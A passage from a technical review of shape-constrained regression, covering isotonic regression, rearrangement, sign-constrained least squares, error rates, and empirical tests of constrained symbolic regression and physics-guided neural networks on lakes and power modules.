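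The set must also be convex. Sequences that rise to a single peak and then fall do not form a convex set, because the average of two such sequences can have two peaks. For example, suppose the true values are 1, 0 and 0, with the peak at the start, and the measurements are 1, 0 and 1.1. The single-peaked sequence nearest to the measurements is 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1, which has its peak at the wrong end. Replacing the measurements with this sequence raises the summed squared error against the true values from 1.21 to 1.71.

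A single bad measurement can cause this kind of failure however much other data there is. Baraud (2026), in *Isotonic least squares is robust to heteroscedasticity, unimodal least squares is not*, considers a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals 1 between 1/4 and 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. All n measurements are exact except one near 3/4, whose noise has a standard deviation of √n. For large n, the single-peaked least-squares fit has at least a 30 percent chance of a mean absolute error of about 1/8 or more, because moving the peak to the bad measurement adds less squared error than failing to fit that measurement. Isotonic regression is less sensitive to such a measurement, and Baraud bounds its mean absolute error using the average noise level across the measurements instead of the highest.

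Finally, the software must find the nearest point exactly. Symbolic regression and neural networks usually meet neither this condition nor convexity. The average of two formulas is generally longer than either and may exceed the length the search allows, and the average of two networks with 64 hidden units generally needs 128. A genetic search stops after a set number of generations with the best formula it has found, and gradient descent can stop in a poor solution. A search that uses interval arithmetic may even reject the true formula because the bounds it computes are too wide. A constraint can also send the search towards a formula with a different structure, so the constrained result isn't a projection of the unconstrained one. The constrained result may still be more accurate, but only an experiment can show that.

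Lattices and polynomials come closer to meeting the conditions, because a solver can find their best constrained fit. Fitting a kernel regression with a safety margin is also a convex problem, but the margin may exclude the true function.

### Sorting the predictions of any model

If the true function never falls, an engineer can correct the predictions of a fitted network or formula with a guarantee that their average error over the interval won't increase. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2008), in *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, do this by evaluating the fitted curve on a fine, evenly spaced grid and sorting the values into increasing order. The guarantee holds however the original curve was produced, and whether we average absolute errors, squared errors or any higher power.

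The proof relies on swapping two values. Suppose a model predicts 3 and then 2 where the true values are 2 and 3. Swapping the predictions removes both errors. If the true values are both 2.5, swapping leaves the errors the same size, whereas pooling the predictions to 2.5 would remove them. Chernozhukov and colleagues accordingly find that sorting is more accurate for steep functions and pooling for flat ones, and that an average of the two can be more accurate than either for functions in between. With several inputs, the engineer sorts along one input at a time. The order of the inputs can affect the result, but no order increases the error.

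*Shape-Enforcing Operators for Generic Point and Interval Estimators of Functions* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) extends this approach to output limits, convexity and combinations of shape constraints, with a suitable measure of distance for each. Such a correction doesn't change the original model's structure, so the corrected model can keep the advantages of a method that already exploits smoothness.

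### How quickly the error falls

The projection argument says that the error doesn't grow, but not how small it becomes. For isotonic regression we can estimate that. Suppose the true values rise by a total of V over n evenly spaced measurements, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging m neighbours reduces the variance of the noise to σ²/m, but the true values in the group differ by about Vm/n. The two sources of error balance when m³ = σ²n²/V², which gives a mean squared error of the order of

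(σ²V/n)^(2/3)

Guntuboyina and Sen give a bound of this form, plus a smaller term, and report that for a wide range of V, no method can improve on its order in the worst case. The same is true for falling functions. If friction falls by 0.02 over 100 clutch tests with noise of 0.01, the balance is at about 14 tests per group, and the typical error is roughly 0.003 before constant factors.

Flat functions are easier because pooling can average over longer stretches. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) shows that the mean squared error ranges from the order of (log n)/n for a constant function to n^(−2/3) in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. For a constant function and normally distributed noise, it is exactly

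(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

or 0.052σ² for 100 measurements. Shang (2026), in a paper on error rates for constrained least squares, derives a rate for each individual true sequence that obeys the constraint, at any noise level.

A staircase approximates a smooth function poorly. If the true function has two derivatives, a suitable smoothing method can achieve a mean squared error of order n^(−4/5) without using monotonicity. Ten times as much data then divides the error by 6.3, compared with 4.6 at the rate n^(−2/3). Engineers can use both smoothness and monotonicity by smoothing and pooling. *Estimating a Smooth Monotone Regression Function* (Mammen, 1991) shows that the order of these two steps makes little difference in large samples.

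Meyer compared isotonic regression with constrained and unconstrained splines on simulated data. The true function was a line rising from 0 to 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With 200 measurements, the root-mean-square error was 0.25 for isotonic regression, 0.17 for an unconstrained smoothing spline and 0.15 for a three-piece spline constrained to rise. The constraint may not account for all of the difference between the two splines, because the unconstrained one had many more pieces. On a steep S-shaped curve, the three-piece constrained spline couldn't bend sharply enough, and its error was 0.26, compared with 0.22 for the unconstrained spline. A constrained spline with five pieces had an error of 0.16 on the same curve.

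The error also falls more slowly with added data when there are more inputs. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (2017) proves that with d ≥ 3 inputs and n data points, the mean squared error can't fall faster than n^(−2/d), even if the true function is constant. With six inputs, ten times as much data divides the error by at most about 2.2, ignoring constant factors.

### Why the gain shrinks

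A constraint changes a fit only if the fit would otherwise violate it. Suppose friction falls in a straight line by 0.02 between 50 and 150 °C, and the engineer fits a straight line to evenly spaced tests with noise of 0.01. With four tests, the fitted line slopes upward about 7 percent of the time. With 100 tests, this happens a few times in a billion, so requiring friction not to rise has practically no effect.

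By contrast, the slope of a degree-five polynomial fitted to 100 tests has the wrong sign at 150 °C more than 40 percent of the time, according to the same kind of variance calculation used earlier for its predictions. Reducing that to 1 percent would take about 20,000 tests, or noise 14 times smaller. The constraint therefore corrects more when the model is flexible, the data are few or noisy, and the true function is nearly flat.

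Chetverikov and Wilhelm (2015), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimation Under Monotonicity*, prove a general version of this. If the true function has a slope above some positive minimum everywhere, then under their conditions the probability that the constrained and unconstrained fits are identical approaches 1 as the sample grows. They study a problem in which noise has an unusually large effect, such as estimating how demand depends on price when unmeasured influences on demand also affect the price. An economist can use production costs to separate the effect of price from those influences, but this magnifies the noise. Their error bound for the constrained fit avoids this magnification as long as the true function isn't too steep, and the steepness allowed decreases as the sample grows. In their simulations, the constraint also produced large gains in finite samples when the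 function was far from flat.

### Non-negative coefficients

Sign constraints can reduce the effect of noise in linear models with many inputs. Suppose two inputs u and v are nearly identical. Ordinary least squares may fit 100u − 99v, which is close to u on most measurements but fits noise by magnifying the small differences between u and v. Requiring non-negative coefficients prevents this because large terms can no longer cancel each other.

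The benefit depends on the inputs. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per measurement and one column per input, and rescale each column so that its squares average 1. Then consider every weighted average of the columns with non-negative weights λ that sum to 1, and find the smallest value of

τ² = ‖Xλ‖²/n

If τ² is well above zero, the columns can't cancel one another. Meinshausen (*Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, 2012) and Slawski and Hein (*Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, 2012) arrived at this condition independently. A standard solver can check it before fitting. It holds, for instance, if the average product of every pair of columns is at least some fixed positive number. Inputs that are always positive often meet this requirement, but subtracting each input's average can make them fail it.

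To see how the condition limits overfitting, suppose that the true coefficients are all zero and the measurements are pure noise. If the fitted coefficients sum to B, the mean square of their predictions adds at least τ²B² to the mean squared error. Matching the noise subtracts at most 2Bc, where c is the largest average product of the noise with any column. The fitted coefficients therefore sum to at most 2c/τ². With p inputs, c is typically no more than about σ√(2 log p / n), so it grows very slowly as the engineer adds inputs.

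When the product of any two different input columns averages zero, τ² = 1/p, and Slawski and Hein show that non-negative least squares can then overfit. About half the coefficients are positive by chance, and the mean squared error on pure noise is σ²p/(2n). This is half the error of ordinary least squares, but it is still proportional to the number of inputs, p. If every input also appears with its sign reversed, the constraint has no effect on the fit, because a negative coefficient on an input is equivalent to a positive one on its reversed copy.

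When the condition holds, Slawski and Hein's error bound for non-negative least squares is of the same order as one for the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Unlike the lasso, which needs a penalty strength, non-negative least squares has no setting to tune. Meinshausen applied non-negative least squares to simulated networks in which losses at internal points affect the flow at the ends. In one network, 22 measurements at the ends were enough to find the two faulty points among 78. Across 1,000 simulated scenarios, adding a limit on the sum of the coefficients generally made the results worse.

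Meyer also uses non-negative coefficients to build shape-constrained splines. A rising spline, for example, is a constant plus a sum of rising curves, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient. Meyer fitted splines to two real data sets, income by age and onion yield by planting density, and the constrained curves barely changed with the number of pieces.

### Why the theorems stop at the data

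The projection argument concerns errors at the measured inputs. Guntuboyina and Sen accept any non-decreasing function that passes through the fitted values as a least-squares solution, so beyond the last measurement, any value at or above the last fitted value fits the data equally well. More data from the same domain would make the last fitted value more accurate but would not determine how the function continues beyond that domain.

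A smaller error inside the domain doesn't imply a smaller error outside it. In the earlier example of a sensor that read low, every condition of the projection argument held, yet the constraint almost doubled the error at x = 2.

An engineer can include predictions outside the training domain in the interval to be sorted, but sorting guarantees only that the average error over the whole interval won't increase. Suppose the true values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the last is outside the training domain, and a model predicts 1, 2, 5 and 4. Sorting gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, which halves the summed squared error but changes the out-of-domain prediction from correct to wrong by 1.

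Meinshausen's bound on the coefficients of a linear model limits the error at any input, however far from the training data, although the limit grows with the size of the inputs. The bound applies at such distances because the theorem assumes that the true relation is linear. To use the bound outside the training domain, the engineer must assume that the same linear formula holds there, and the sign constraint provides no evidence for that.

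## Tests on problems with known formulas

We need the true value of an out-of-domain prediction to tell whether a constraint improves it. Researchers who generate their data from a known formula can compute that value at any input, and they can derive constraints from the formula that should be true. Most of this evidence comes from two studies of symbolic regression by overlapping teams. In both, constraints nearly always made the models behave as required but improved their accuracy much less consistently.

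### Plausible curves and larger errors

Kronberger and colleagues used 42 instances: 19 synthetic problems, each with and without a little noise, and four real data sets. A genetic search starts from random formulas and can produce a different formula each time, so they ran every search 30 times on each instance.

The unconstrained searches rarely found formulas that obeyed the constraints, even with noiseless data. For the friction plates, they also produced formulas that gave extreme values as soon as inputs left the measured range. The constrained searches produced plausible curves there, but their accuracy is unknown because nobody had measured friction at those inputs.

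The constraints usually increased the error on held-out data. Plain genetic programming predicted better without them on 27 of the 42 instances. Kronberger and colleagues suspect that rejecting so many formulas, some of them valid, slows the search and reduces the variety of formulas it explores.

All three problems come from the search rather than the constraints, and the results for polynomials support this explanation. A solver can find the best constrained polynomial directly, without breeding or rejecting candidates, and constrained polynomials had the lowest test errors in the study. They were also much longer than the formulas from the genetic searches.

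### A test set from the edge of the data

Haider and colleagues measured out-of-domain error. They took 13 formulas from physics textbooks, with two to nine inputs, and fitted models to 100 points from each. The constraints required the output to be non-negative and, for most inputs, specified whether it should rise or fall as the input increased. For the out-of-domain tests, they added three artificial problems (Pagie, Kotanchek and UnwrappedBall) in which the output changes direction partway through each input's range.

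A point went into the test set if it lay in the lowest or highest tenth of any input's range, and the models were fitted only to points from the middle. For an input that runs from 1 to 2, the training domain covers 1.1 to 1.9, so no test point is more than 0.1 outside it. The Pagie problem had margins of 30 percent at each end, so its models were fitted to inputs between −2 and 2 and tested as far out as −5 and 5.

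The middle region shrinks as inputs are added, from 64 percent of the box of input ranges with two inputs to only 13 percent with nine. With nine inputs, most of the box counts as out-of-domain, although no single input is far outside its training range.

Haider and colleagues compared eight methods at noise levels of 0, 10, 30 and 100 percent. Three had no constraints: polynomial regression, plain genetic programming, and genetic programming that also tunes each formula's coefficients by least squares. Another three were constrained versions of these. They ran the last two, NSGA-II and MOEA/D, only with constraints. Both methods minimize each constraint violation alongside the error.

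The final formulas from the in-domain experiment were checked at 100,000 random points. Depending on the noise level, between 42 and 94 percent of the formulas from the two unconstrained genetic searches broke at least one constraint. For NSGA-II and MOEA/D the figure never exceeded 1.6 percent, so the constrained searches achieved their first aim, which was to produce formulas that obey the constraints.

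### Five methods against three

Haider and colleagues ran each genetic search 30 times on each problem and took the median error. They then compared the best constrained method with the best unconstrained one and counted the problems on which the constrained method was better, equal or worse.

| Noise level | In-domain (13 problems): better / equal / worse | Out-of-domain (16 problems): better / equal / worse |
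|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 / 6 / 5 | 0 / 4 / 12 |
| 10% | 12 / 0 / 1 | 7 / 0 / 9 |
| 30% | 9 / 0 / 4 | 5 / 1 / 10 |
| 100% | 10 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 0 / 6 |

(The medians they publish give 6 / 1 / 9 for the out-of-domain tests at 30 percent noise, a difference of one problem.)

The tests compare five constrained methods with three unconstrained ones, so the constrained group would have the best result more often even if constraints made no difference. Without correcting for this, constraints appear to help a great deal in-domain once there is noise, but out-of-domain only when the noise is very high.

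NSGA-II and MOEA/D have no unconstrained versions, so a fair comparison leaves them out. Without them, the in-domain advantage disappears. The constrained methods are better on six problems and worse on seven at each of the three noise levels above zero. The out-of-domain counts hardly change.

The in-domain advantage therefore comes almost entirely from NSGA-II, and it may be due more to how NSGA-II searches than to the constraints. Even without noise, NSGA-II had a lower in-domain error than plain genetic programming on seven problems and a higher error on two. Running NSGA-II without its constraint objectives would test this, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

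Results from NSGA-II, which doesn't reject failing formulas outright, support Kronberger and colleagues' explanation for the larger errors of constrained searches. On ten problems with noiseless data, NSGA-II had a lower in-domain error than the search that rejects such formulas, and on the other three the errors were the same. This advantage did not extend beyond the training domain, where NSGA-II was better on six problems, equal on four and worse on six.

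### Comparing each method with its constrained version

The fairest comparison in the study is between each unconstrained method and its constrained version. The table gives the counts of better / equal / worse results for the constrained version, calculated from the published medians.

| Method | Region | 0% noise | 10% noise | 30% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | In-domain | 3 / 4 / 6 | 6 / 1 / 6 | 8 / 0 / 5 | 7 / 5 / 1 |
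| Plain genetic programming | In-domain | 0 / 3 / 10 | 7 / 0 / 6 | 8 / 0 / 5 | 6 / 0 / 7 |
| Genetic programming with tuned coefficients | In-domain | 1 / 5 / 7 | 6 / 0 / 7 | 8 / 0 / 5 | 10 / 0 / 3 |
| Polynomials | Out-of-domain | 8 / 5 / 3 | 12 / 1 / 3 | 12 / 1 / 3 | 9 / 3 / 4 |
| Plain genetic programming | Out-of-domain | 1 / 3 / 12 | 6 / 0 / 10 | 7 / 0 / 9 | 9 / 0 / 7 |
| Genetic programming with tuned coefficients | Out-of-domain | 0 / 3 / 13 | 9 / 1 / 6 | 9 / 0 / 7 | 9 / 0 / 7 |

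The constraints helped polynomials most, and they helped more outside the training domain than inside it. If constraints made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. The projection argument doesn't explain the larger benefit outside the domain, because it covers only errors at the measured inputs. A likelier explanation is that polynomials go wrong outside their data by turning sharply up or down, and a constraint that covers the margins rules out many of those turns.

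For plain genetic programming, the constraints were harmful without noise and made little overall difference with it. A split of 9 to 7 could easily arise by chance. But the effect on individual problems could be large in either direction. At 100 percent noise, the constraints reduced the out-of-domain error from 26.1 to 6.6 on a formula for an electric field, but increased it from 40.9 to 77.7 on a formula from quantum mechanics.

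Constrained searches may have had trouble with the quantum formula because it contains the square of a sine. When u covers a wide range, interval arithmetic bounds sin(u) · sin(u) by −1 and 1 because it treats the two factors as independent (the dependency problem), so a valid formula written that way can fail the check.

The choice of model class mattered more than the constraints. At 10 percent noise, genetic programming without constraints had a lower out-of-domain error than constrained polynomials on 13 of the 16 problems. An engineer whose polynomials extrapolate badly can improve them by adding constraints, but may gain more by switching to another kind of model.

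Medians also hide the occasional run that goes badly wrong. In their plots of out-of-domain errors at 100 percent noise, Haider and colleagues cut off 10 extreme results from unconstrained methods and 13 from constrained ones. Of those 13, eight came from the version that changes coefficients after the check, five came from NSGA-II, and none came from the search that rejects failing formulas. All five NSGA-II results were on physics problems, where the constraints set no upper limit on the output, so a formula could satisfy every constraint and still predict far too high a value.

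### Why constraints helped on Pagie

The largest improvements were on Pagie. Its formula is

f(x, y) = 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴)

Each term is zero at the origin and levels off towards 1 in both directions. The constraints required the output to stay between 0 and 2, to fall as a negative input increases towards zero, and to rise as a positive input increases.

At 10 percent noise, the unconstrained polynomials had an NMSE of 388,000 on the margins, and the constrained ones had 63. If test points are spread evenly over the margins, any model whose predictions stay between 0 and 2 has an NMSE of at most about 2,100, so just clipping the unconstrained predictions to that range would have removed more than 99 percent of the error. The constrained polynomials did learn something useful about the function, since always predicting 2 would give an NMSE of about 170. But 63 is still a poor result,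 because always predicting the average of the test data gives 100.

The constraints helped plain genetic programming on Pagie at every noise level:

| Noise level | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 79.1 | 20.4 |
| 30% | 377.2 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 90.1 | 55.7 |

Haider and colleagues plotted the 30 models from each search. Outside the range of the data, the unconstrained curves from plain genetic programming spread widely, while the constrained ones stayed much closer together.

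Pagie differs from the physics problems in two ways that favour constraints. Its margins are much wider, so an unconstrained model's errors can grow larger, and its constraints include an upper limit on the output. In the physics problems, the test points lie so close to the training domain that even a badly shaped formula may not be far off. The study can't separate the effects of these two differences because no other problem has margins of 30 percent.

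### When a search finds the true formula

With noiseless data, unconstrained genetic programming with tuned coefficients found Pagie's exact formula in all 30 runs. Its predictions were perfect at any distance from the training data, so no constraint could improve them. The constrained version did slightly worse, with an NMSE of 1.1. The unconstrained version's median out-of-domain error rounded to zero on nine of the 16 problems, and the constrained version's did so on three.

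The true formula satisfies every correct constraint, so a perfect search would find it with or without the constraints. An actual search reaches it by way of imperfect formulas, many of which violate a constraint. If the search discards those formulas, it may never reach the true one.

At 10 percent noise, the search with tuned coefficients no longer found Pagie's formula. It fitted some of the noise, and several of its curves rose or fell steeply outside the data. Adding the constraints reduced its median error from 32.4 to 22.5. So constraints help little in this kind of search when the data are precise and the true formula is short.

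### Constant formulas on Kotanchek and UnwrappedBall

On Kotanchek, constrained searches failed in a peculiar way. Its formula is

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−(x₁ − 1)²) / (1.2 + (x₂ − 2.5)²)

which has a single peak at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2.5. At 10 percent noise, all four constrained genetic searches had the same median out-of-domain error to two decimal places, 265.25. Without constraints, plain genetic programming had 38.6 and the version with tuned coefficients 15.2.

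The four different searches probably have the same error because they found the same model. That model is probably a constant, since a constant satisfies every condition on the slope or the curvature. A constant equal to the average output in the training domain would have an NMSE of about 250 on Kotanchek's margins, close to the value the searches share. This NMSE is above 100 because the average output is much higher in the middle of the domain than in the margins. A similar estimate for UnwrappedBall gives roughly 800, and most of the constrained genetic searches had errors between 800 and 900 on that problem.

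One possible reason is that some of the published constraints are false for the true functions. One requires Kotanchek's second derivative with respect to x₂ to be non-negative when x₂ is below 2.5 and non-positive when it is above. But the true function curves downwards on both sides near its peak and upwards farther away. A constraint on UnwrappedBall's second derivative is also false.

The list may contain a misprint, however. The conditions would be correct if the second derivatives were first derivatives, because the output rises up to the peak and falls after it. The study also prints Kotanchek's formula without the minus sign in the exponential. Without that sign, the output would reach the thousands, but the constraints limit it to between 0 and 1. It is therefore unclear whether the searches had to satisfy the false conditions or whether those conditions appear only in the paper.

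The results for UnwrappedBall suggest a misprint in the conditions. Under the printed conditions, a search could use a parabola in each input that peaks slightly above 3, which would fit the data far better than a constant. This parabola would violate the correct conditions because it is still rising between 3 and its peak.

Constraints of this kind are enough to explain the constant formulas, even when the constraints are true. If the output must not decrease as x₁ rises to 1 and must not increase beyond that, a smooth function must have zero slope at x₁ = 1. The formula exp(−(x₁ − 1.01)²) is an excellent approximation, but it rises between 1 and 1.01, so it breaks the constraint. A search that sets coefficients by random changes or by fitting noisy data will almost never put the peak at exactly 1, whereas any constant satisfies the constraint.

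The turning point on the Pagie problem is at zero. Any formula that contains x only as x² has zero slope there, whatever its coefficients, so a search can satisfy the constraint by finding a formula of that form. A polynomial solver adjusts all the coefficients together, so it can satisfy this kind of constraint exactly wherever the turning point lies. On the Kotanchek problem at 10 percent noise, constrained polynomials had an out-of-domain error of 14.5, the lowest of the eight methods.

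The constrained searches never found a useful model of Kotanchek that obeyed the constraint, so their failure there is weak evidence about whether a true constraint helps extrapolation. If we leave out Kotanchek and UnwrappedBall, the constraints helped plain genetic programming on nine problems and harmed it on five at 100 percent noise. At 10 percent noise, they still harmed it on more problems (eight) than they helped (six).

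An engineer is likely to meet the same difficulty. Suppose specialists know that friction rises with sliding speed to a peak and then falls, and they estimate that the peak is at 2 metres per second. A search that enforces this estimate may reject every formula that peaks at 2.05. Leaving a gap between the two regions, for example by requiring friction to rise below 1.8 and fall above 2.2, would use what the specialists know without requiring an exact peak.

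### The same result in different summaries

The abstract of the preprint by Haider and colleagues states that shape constraints help to improve extrapolation, but the conclusion reports no convincing evidence that they do so in general and describes the effect as "very problem specific". The conclusion fits the data better. The abstract would be accurate for polynomials or for Pagie, but not for the genetic searches that are the paper's main subject.

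The claim no longer appears in the abstract of the journal version, *Shape-constrained multi-objective genetic programming for symbolic regression* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2023). The abstract mentions the out-of-domain tests and reports that NSGA-II had the best overall ranks at high noise. In the preprint's rank tests at 100 percent noise, NSGA-II came first both in-domain and out-of-domain, but its lead over the best unconstrained search was not statistically significant. In the out-of-domain tests without noise, genetic programming with tuned coefficients ranked significantly higher than NSGA-II.

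Later papers often repeat the more favourable account. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* treats it as established that shape constraints make models more robust and reliable for very noisy data and for extrapolation. In their review of earlier work in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan and Kronberger (2025) credit both central studies with better predictions outside the training data, although the first had found plausible behaviour there but larger errors on held-out data. In *Automated Inference of Domain Knowledge in Scientific Machine Learning*, Bachinger, Haider and colleagues (2025) make the more cautious claim that prior knowledge can improve extrapolation, which the results on Pagie support.

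Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "extrapolation behaviour", which can refer to either the shape of a model's curve outside the data or the accuracy of its predictions there. Both studies found a large improvement in how believable the shape was, but the improvement in accuracy depended on the method, the noise and the problem.

### Looser checks and constrained coefficients

If constrained searches do badly because they reject too many useful formulas, a less strict check might help. Haider, De Franca and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Optimistic and Pessimistic Constraint Evaluation in Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, compared interval arithmetic with a check at sampled points. The sampled check gave better out-of-domain predictions, but interval arithmetic worked better at high noise levels.

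Both results have a plausible explanation. A sampled check rejects hardly any valid formulas, so the search has more good ones to choose from. Interval arithmetic tends to favour short formulas in which each input appears only once or twice, since these have the tightest bounds, and short formulas are less able to fit noise. If this explanation is right, some of the benefit of a pessimistic check at high noise arises because the check happens to favour short formulas, and limiting formula length directly might have the same effect.

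An engineer who also wants a guarantee could use the sampled check during the search, then split the input ranges into small pieces and apply interval arithmetic to only the final candidates. This would take far less computation than splitting the ranges for every formula in the search.

Another approach is to use the constraints when setting a formula's coefficients. In most of the searches described so far, the constraints only affect which formulas are kept. If a formula has the right structure but slightly wrong coefficients that violate the constraints, the search rejects it and never adjusts the coefficients to satisfy them.

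In *Shape Constraints in Symbolic Regression Using Penalized Least Squares* (2024), Martinek, Reuter and colleagues penalize constraint violations at sampled points, add this penalty to the squared error, and minimize the total using its gradient. For the Kotanchek function, such a penalty would move a model's peak from 1.01 towards 1, but it might leave a small violation that a strict check would reject.

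They tested three variants of their algorithm on three synthetic formulas, changing the noise level in one set of tests and reducing the training data in the other. Constraints helped most when data were scarce. Penalizing violations while fitting the coefficients was sometimes significantly better than using the constraints only to select formulas, and never significantly worse. Three formulas are too few to show how often an engineer should expect a gain, but the result is consistent with the other evidence that how a search handles a constraint matters a great deal.

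### Artificial data from another model

Ramlan and Kronberger tested a remedy that needs no knowledge of the physics. They fit one model, the teacher, to the measurements and used it to predict the output at new inputs where data were sparse. They then fit a second model, the student, to both the measurements and these artificial points. They hoped that a teacher with steady behaviour outside the data, such as a random forest, would stop a symbolic regression student from producing extreme values there.

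The study used six data sets, including measurements of wine and pollen. The extrapolation region was the sparsest 10 percent of the samples, identified by a density estimate. Each artificial input was a sample from a sparse region, shifted by a small random amount. The teachers and students were neural networks, random forests and two versions of genetic programming, one that chose the formula with the lowest training error and one that balanced error against the formula's length. Four teachers, four students and six data sets gave 96 combinations.

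The artificial data reduced the extrapolation error in 52 of the 96 cases, and the reduction was statistically significant in 43 of them. In the other 44 cases the error did not fall, and in many it rose sharply. One neural network's error on the pollen data more than doubled. The significance tests covered only improvements, so they do not show how many of the increases in error were also statistically significant.

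Extrapolation error fell in 31 of 48 combinations when the student was a genetic programming model, compared with 21 of 48 when it was a neural network or random forest. One pairing improved on all six data sets. It had a genetic programming teacher chosen for low error and a genetic programming student chosen for a balance of error and length. Ramlan and Kronberger suggest that these two versions learn different things from the same data, but chance could also explain the result. If each combination had independently had a 54 percent chance of improving, which was the overall rate, at least one of the 16 pairings would have improved on all six data sets about a third of the time.

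Artificial points contain no new information about the true function. They reproduce the teacher model's extrapolation, so if the teacher is a random forest, the student's predictions flatten outside the data whether or not the real quantity does. A shape constraint can add information that the measurements lack if the engineer's knowledge is correct. Ramlan and Kronberger did not compare their method with shape constraints on the same problems, so we can't say which reduces the error more.

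They found that models with a low error on ordinary test data nearly always had a low error in the sparse regions as well. They therefore recommend fitting several student models, with and without artificial data, and keeping the one that does best on held-out measurements. This is sensible for points at the edge of a data set, which come from the same source as the rest, but it would be risky for a clutch plate at 220 °C, well beyond any measurement.

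## Tests on physical systems and neural networks

Nobody knows the exact formula for the temperature of a lake or the strength of concrete, so to test extrapolation on such systems, researchers have to fit a model to some of the measurements and hide the rest. The test depends on which measurements they hide. Hiding a random fifth of the data tests in-domain prediction. Hiding later years or entire machines makes the test harder, but the hidden data usually cover the same seasons and operating conditions as the rest. A model has to extrapolate only if the researchers hide part of an input's range, for example every concrete sample older than 15 days. Most tests of constrained neural networks are of the first two kinds.

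### Lake temperature

Water is densest at about 4 °C, and denser water sinks, so the density of a lake should never fall with depth. Temperature should therefore never rise with depth in summer, or fall with depth in water colder than 4 °C. A standard formula converts temperature to density (10 °C gives 999.7 kilograms per cubic metre and 20 °C gives 998.2), so a modeler can predict temperature and still check the constraint on density.

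In *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017) predicted the temperature of two American lakes, Mille Lacs and Mendota, from the weather, the depth and the day of the year. They added physical knowledge in two steps, which lets us separate the effect of each. First they gave the network an extra input, the temperature predicted by a physical simulation of the lake. Then they added a penalty for predictions in which water density fell with depth. They trained the network on 3,000 measurements from the beginning and end of each lake's record and tested it on measurements from the middle.

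On Lake Mendota, the root-mean-square error was 2.77 °C for the simulation alone, 2.07 °C for a plain network, 1.93 °C for a network with the simulated temperatures, and 1.79 °C for a network with both the simulated temperatures and the penalty. The simulated temperatures and the penalty therefore each account for half of the improvement over the plain network. On Mille Lacs, the two together reduced the error from 1.18 to 0.73 °C. Without the penalty, the networks' predictions for Mille Lacs violated the density rule on more than 70 percent of dates, even with the simulated temperatures, and adding the penalty almost eliminated these violations.

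This is good evidence for an in-domain gain. The test dates fall between two training periods and cover the same seasons and depths. The penalty also covered the test dates, because computing it requires the weather and the simulation but no measured temperature. That is a sensible way to fill a gap in an old record, but a forecaster couldn't compute the penalty for next year because the weather is still unknown.

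*Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty* (Daw, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared a hard constraint with a soft one. Both versions use an LSTM, a network that works through a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next, in this case from the surface of a lake to the bottom. In the hard version, the network predicts how much the water's density increases at each step, and a ReLU unit prevents that increase from being negative. A small second network then converts density to temperature. The soft version is an ordinary LSTM with a penalty for predictions that imply density decreases with depth.

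They trained on data from the first four years and tested on later ones. They estimated uncertainty with dropout, making each prediction 100 times with about a fifth of the units switched off at random each time. The table gives the errors in °C and, in brackets, the share of neighbouring depths that broke the density rule.

| Lake | Constraint | Single predictions | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
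| Mendota | None | 2.25 (32%) | 1.63 (10%) |
| Mendota | Soft | 2.30 (34%) | 1.62 (12%) |
| Mendota | Hard | 2.09 (1%) | 1.63 (0%) |
| Falling Creek | None | 2.96 (28%) | 2.27 (7%) |
| Falling Creek | Soft | 2.84 (27%) | 2.12 (8%) |
| Falling Creek | Hard | 2.19 (0%) | 1.88 (0%) |

The penalty did not even reduce the violations. Daw and colleagues attribute this to dropout, because small random changes to a network can undo what the network learned from the penalty. The earlier study did not use dropout when predicting, and it applied its penalty on a dense grid of depths and dates.

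The hard constraint nearly eliminated the violations on both lakes but reduced the error of the averaged prediction on only one. One reason may be that a violation can be tiny. The study counts any fall in density of more than 0.00001 kilograms per cubic metre as a violation, which near 10 °C corresponds to a temperature difference of about 0.0001 °C. Correcting such a violation makes the profile plausible but has no visible effect on an error of 1.63 °C.

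At Falling Creek, a small reservoir in Virginia, the error of the averaged prediction fell by 17 percent. The constraint may not explain the whole improvement, because only the hard version also trained on density values, calculated from the measured temperatures. All three networks had simulated temperatures as an input, so these can't explain the difference. A fair control would train on density too, without forcing it to rise. The hard version guarantees that the density inside the network follows the rule, but not the temperature that the second network produces from it, which may be why 1 percent of the single predictions for Mendota still broke the rule.

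### Power modules near the end of their lives

An electric car's inverter contains power modules, which switch large currents. Repeated heating and cooling cracks their wire connections until some wires lift off. In *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules*, Scarpa, Kusmenko and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a module's life has passed, on a scale from 0 (new) to 1 (failed). This fraction can only rise as the module runs, although the voltage used to estimate it sometimes jumps when a wire lifts off.

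Their plain networks used only the current and the relative change in voltage as inputs. They then added four inputs that summarize the module's history, such as the sum of all its temperature swings. Finally, they added a penalty wherever the estimate fell as one of these four inputs rose. The table gives the mean absolute error as a fraction of a module's life.

| Network | Current and voltage | With history | With history and penalty |
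|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the present cycle only | 0.093 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Also uses ten past voltages | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.063 |
| Carries a memory | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

For the network with a memory, the history inputs reduced the error by 0.027, and the penalty reduced it by another 0.001. According to the abstract, the inputs and the penalty together reduce the error by about 70 percent. In the results, the best network's error is 59 percent lower than that of a one-line formula based on voltage, and 58 percent lower without the penalty.

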